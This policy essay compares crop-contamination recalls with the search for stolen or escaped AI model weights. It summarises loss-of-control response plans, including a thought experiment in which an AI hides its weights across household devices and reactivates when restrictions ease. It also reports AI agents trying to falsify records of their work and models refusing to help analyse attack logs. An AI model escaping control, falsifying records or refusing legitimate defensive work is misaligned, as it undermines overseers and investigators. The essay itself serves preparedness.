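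In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments by companies (summarised by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). According to TIME, the centre wanted officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency. The UK Government (2026) has invited views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general law for crises.

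The EU's AI Act is closer to a recall law. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine providers that do not comply. But a provider can recall a model only from people it can identify and reach, which rules out most holders of a leaked file.

Other governments have at least included AI incidents in their emergency planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Listing these risks helps officials prepare, but it does not give them legal power to search servers.

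### Plans for an AI system that resists removal

Several published plans deal with a harder case, in which an AI system is running its own copies and nobody controls it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two stages. Containment stops the system from operating by cutting off what it needs, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Neutralisation then eliminates the remaining copies. If officials restore the networks before neutralisation is complete, the surviving copies can run again.

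The measures become more drastic as the danger grows. The mildest disrupt only a single data centre, and the next restrict networks and computing more widely. The last shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could itself harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve these for an imminent loss of human control over the future.

He also describes how a copy might outlast the response. An AI system could split its weights among many household devices and leave a small program running that monitors the news. When reports suggested that officials were relaxing their measures, the program would reassemble the model and start it. This is a thought experiment, and such a scattered model would run very slowly. The only certain remedies he identifies are keeping the restrictions in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment.

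Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. None would be a proportionate response to one stolen file. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) offers governments more practical advice, which is to strengthen security around model weights before anything escapes.

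Copies can also cross borders faster than diplomats can negotiate a response. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for states to agree. The UN's office for digital technology, for example, could write one for AI incidents. This could speed up warnings between countries, but national authorities would still have to seize or switch off the machines running the copies.

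### Where the comparison with grain breaks down

The crop recalls suggest eight measures, from preparing a test in advance to deciding when to stop looking. How well each one carries over depends on some basic differences between grain and files:

| | Unapproved grain | Unauthorised AI copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaction to a search** | None | The holder can hide or alter it, and an AI system might do so itself |
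| **Effect of spreading** | Mixing dilutes it | Every duplicate is complete |
| **Effect of time** | People and animals eat it, or it rots | It stays intact on a disk |
| **Starting again** | Needs land and a growing season | Needs one surviving file and a suitable computer |
| **Cost of use** | Low | High for the largest models |
| **Value over time** | Fairly steady | Falls as better models appear |

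The last two differences favour the people searching. Most of the others favour whoever has the copy.

### Preparing a test and sharing it

European importers had to keep out Bt10 before anyone had validated a test for it. An AI developer can avoid the same problem by recording a model's fingerprint during training and checking that it still works on fine-tuned and quantised versions. The Fireworks theft is a reason to do this for unfinished models too.

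A test would also help governments decide whom to hold responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it.

The comparison with crops fails if a thief retrains a stolen model to evade the test, because nobody modified StarLink to evade the test strips. Developers therefore need more than one kind of test and should expect the simplest to fail first.

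Giving the test to outsiders is harder for AI than for crops. The reference material for a crop test can be a few grams of flour, but comparing weights requires the model itself, so every laboratory that receives it becomes another place from which it could leak. Miqu, for example, leaked through a customer that Mistral had trusted with a copy.

Developers can avoid this problem for exact duplicates by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file. A model library could calculate the hash of every upload and block any match, and nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so this method misses altered copies. To detect those, an independent body could keep the original on isolated computers and compare suspect files with it there. Investigators could also compare the two models' answers to a set of prompts, provided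 they kept the prompts secret so that nobody could train a copy to answer them differently.

Outside investigators also need tools that won't refuse the work. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that after Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it analysed the attack logs with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because Anthropic's models had refused to. Investigators should test their tools on realistic material before an emergency to find out what they will refuse.

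### Warning others and keeping records

Early disclosure is valuable for AI, but news of leaked weights can attract more downloaders and give a thief time to move the file. Disclosure did not carry this risk for crops; the news about taco shells did not make StarLink harder to find.

A developer could reduce this risk by first warning model libraries, cloud providers and governments in confidence, as the US government could have warned importing countries about Bt10. Secrecy is pointless once a torrent is public, and people whose data may be at risk need to know in any case. Fireworks notified Notion, a software company that used its services, on 2 November, nearly four weeks after discovering the first breach. Notion was then able to disconnect its systems and delete its data there.

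Prompt disclosure also depends on noticing the problem. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, within days of the intrusion and before it knew whose models had attacked it. James cites a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI says it did not realise this until 20 July, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter duty to report.

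Records should be easier to keep for AI than for rice. USDA could not trace LL601 partly because breeders had thrown away the early seed, whereas an AI developer can store every version of a model and a list of who received it. The developer can also mark each customer's copy differently, so that it can trace a leak to the customer who received that copy. Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, had a watermark, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did not say whether it had helped the company identify the customer.

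However, an archive of old models is worth stealing, and an intruder can copy it from another continent. A developer could keep fingerprints of every version but delete the weights it no longer needs. It should also store its access logs where its own AI agents cannot edit them, since in July OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their work.

### Controlling the hardware

The rice and flax recalls relied heavily on clean foundation seed, because later seed descended from it. Any copy of an AI model can be used to make more, so replacing the developer's own file would not remove unauthorised copies or stop more from being made.

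Every running copy needs hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it. Checks at data centres could therefore work somewhat like tests on grain arriving at a mill. Gruetzemacher points to a short period after an escape when an AI system still depends on computers that investigators can identify. Authorities would need the legal power and the right contacts in advance, since that period could end before they had drafted an order.

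Control of hardware weakens as people find ways to run models on cheaper machines. Miqu has about 70 billion weights. A model of that size takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which normally requires data-centre chips. Rounded to half a byte each, the weights take up 35 gigabytes and fit on two high-end gaming cards. The most advanced models are probably far too large for two such cards. Any of them would still fit on ordinary disks, so people could store copies even if hardware controls kept them from running the models.

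### Paying for cooperation

A farmer who sold his StarLink corn to the buy-back programme no longer had it, but someone who sells back a stolen model can keep a copy, and the buyer has no way to check. Payment would also reward the theft and encourage more thefts.

Aventis's payments to grain elevators that reported StarLink are a better model. A cloud provider that finds a suspicious copy may lose a customer by reporting it, and a business may fear blame if an intruder has used its server. A developer could cover their costs and promise not to sue those who report promptly. It could also offer a reward for information, which might be the only way to learn of a copy on a private machine.

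Someone also has to fund the search. Many AI companies have the money, as the large crop developers did. Investors valued Fireworks, for example, at $17.5 billion in July 2026. Deciding which company should pay is harder. In the Fireworks theft, the affected weights belonged to its customers, Fireworks was storing them, and one of the two break-ins came through another firm's cloud. Contracts could specify in advance who must pay for an investigation.

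Money would achieve less with AI copies than it did with StarLink, though. Aventis could buy most of a harvest, but no sum would have bought back every copy of LLaMA. If a copied model caused a catastrophe, the damages could exceed the value of any company, so insurance or a shared fund would have to be in place beforehand. A company that expects to pay for every copy it finds also has a reason not to look, as Bayer had with LL601.

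### Deciding when to stop

Each month of clean tests made it more likely that Bt10 had gone, because Syngenta had withdrawn the seed and animals eat feed within months. Months without any sign of an unauthorised AI copy are weaker evidence that it has gone, because an unused file can remain in storage.

Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that no copy of a stolen model survives, a 25% chance that one is running somewhere, and a 25% chance that one is stored unused on a disk. Each search would find a running copy nine times in ten but would never find an unused one. After one search that finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls from 50% to about 35%. After a second, it falls to 34%. Further searches that find nothing cannot bring it below one in three, because they cannot detect an unused copy.

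Gruetzemacher says officials should keep each emergency measure against a hostile AI system until they have verified that lifting it is safe. But he excludes detection and verification from his framework, and a rule for when to lift measures needs both. Without a defined test, officials could lift a measure after one quiet week or never lift it.

For StarLink, the EPA applied a more useful standard by asking whether further testing would still reduce the risk. For an AI copy, investigators could ask what a surviving file would let someone do that they could not do already. For LLaMA, the answer is now almost nothing, because far better models are free to download.

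The answer might be different for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Newer models would not make an old copy harmless if their developers had kept that ability from the public. The active search might still have to end when leads ran out, but checks that take little effort could continue indefinitely. Libraries could go on comparing uploads with the hash, and the developer could keep the fingerprint in case a suspect file turned up years later.

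### Harmless traces and willing owners

A sceptic could argue that the crop recalls are the wrong model altogether, because they succeeded only where the traces were harmless and the owners cooperated. The record gives this considerable support. StarLink didn't have to be removed completely, because no one could show that the remaining traces were hurting anybody. Most farmers were willing to come forward, and the developers had reputations and export markets to protect. Europe has had no such cooperation over Chinese rice, and that problem has lasted 20 years. Even a single copy of a stolen AI model could be dangerous if it were held by someone determined to keep it.

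The best reply is that the design of the recalls produced much of this cooperation. StarLink growers and grain elevator operators cooperated largely because the programme paid them. Most businesses that a copied model would pass through are not thieves either. Model libraries, cloud companies and the owners of hijacked servers would generally want the copy gone if someone told them what to look for and made it safe to report.

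Importers without a test for Bt10 and investigators without early samples of Cheniere rice would have been in far more trouble if those crops had been poisonous. Likewise, a ready test, good records and a list of people to call are more valuable when an AI model is dangerous, though they cannot guarantee that the search for copies will succeed.

The objection still holds for the last copy. If a capable thief or a hostile AI system has hidden a copy, nothing in the history of grain recalls shows how to get it back. For the most dangerous models, preventing the first theft matters much more than any recall plan.
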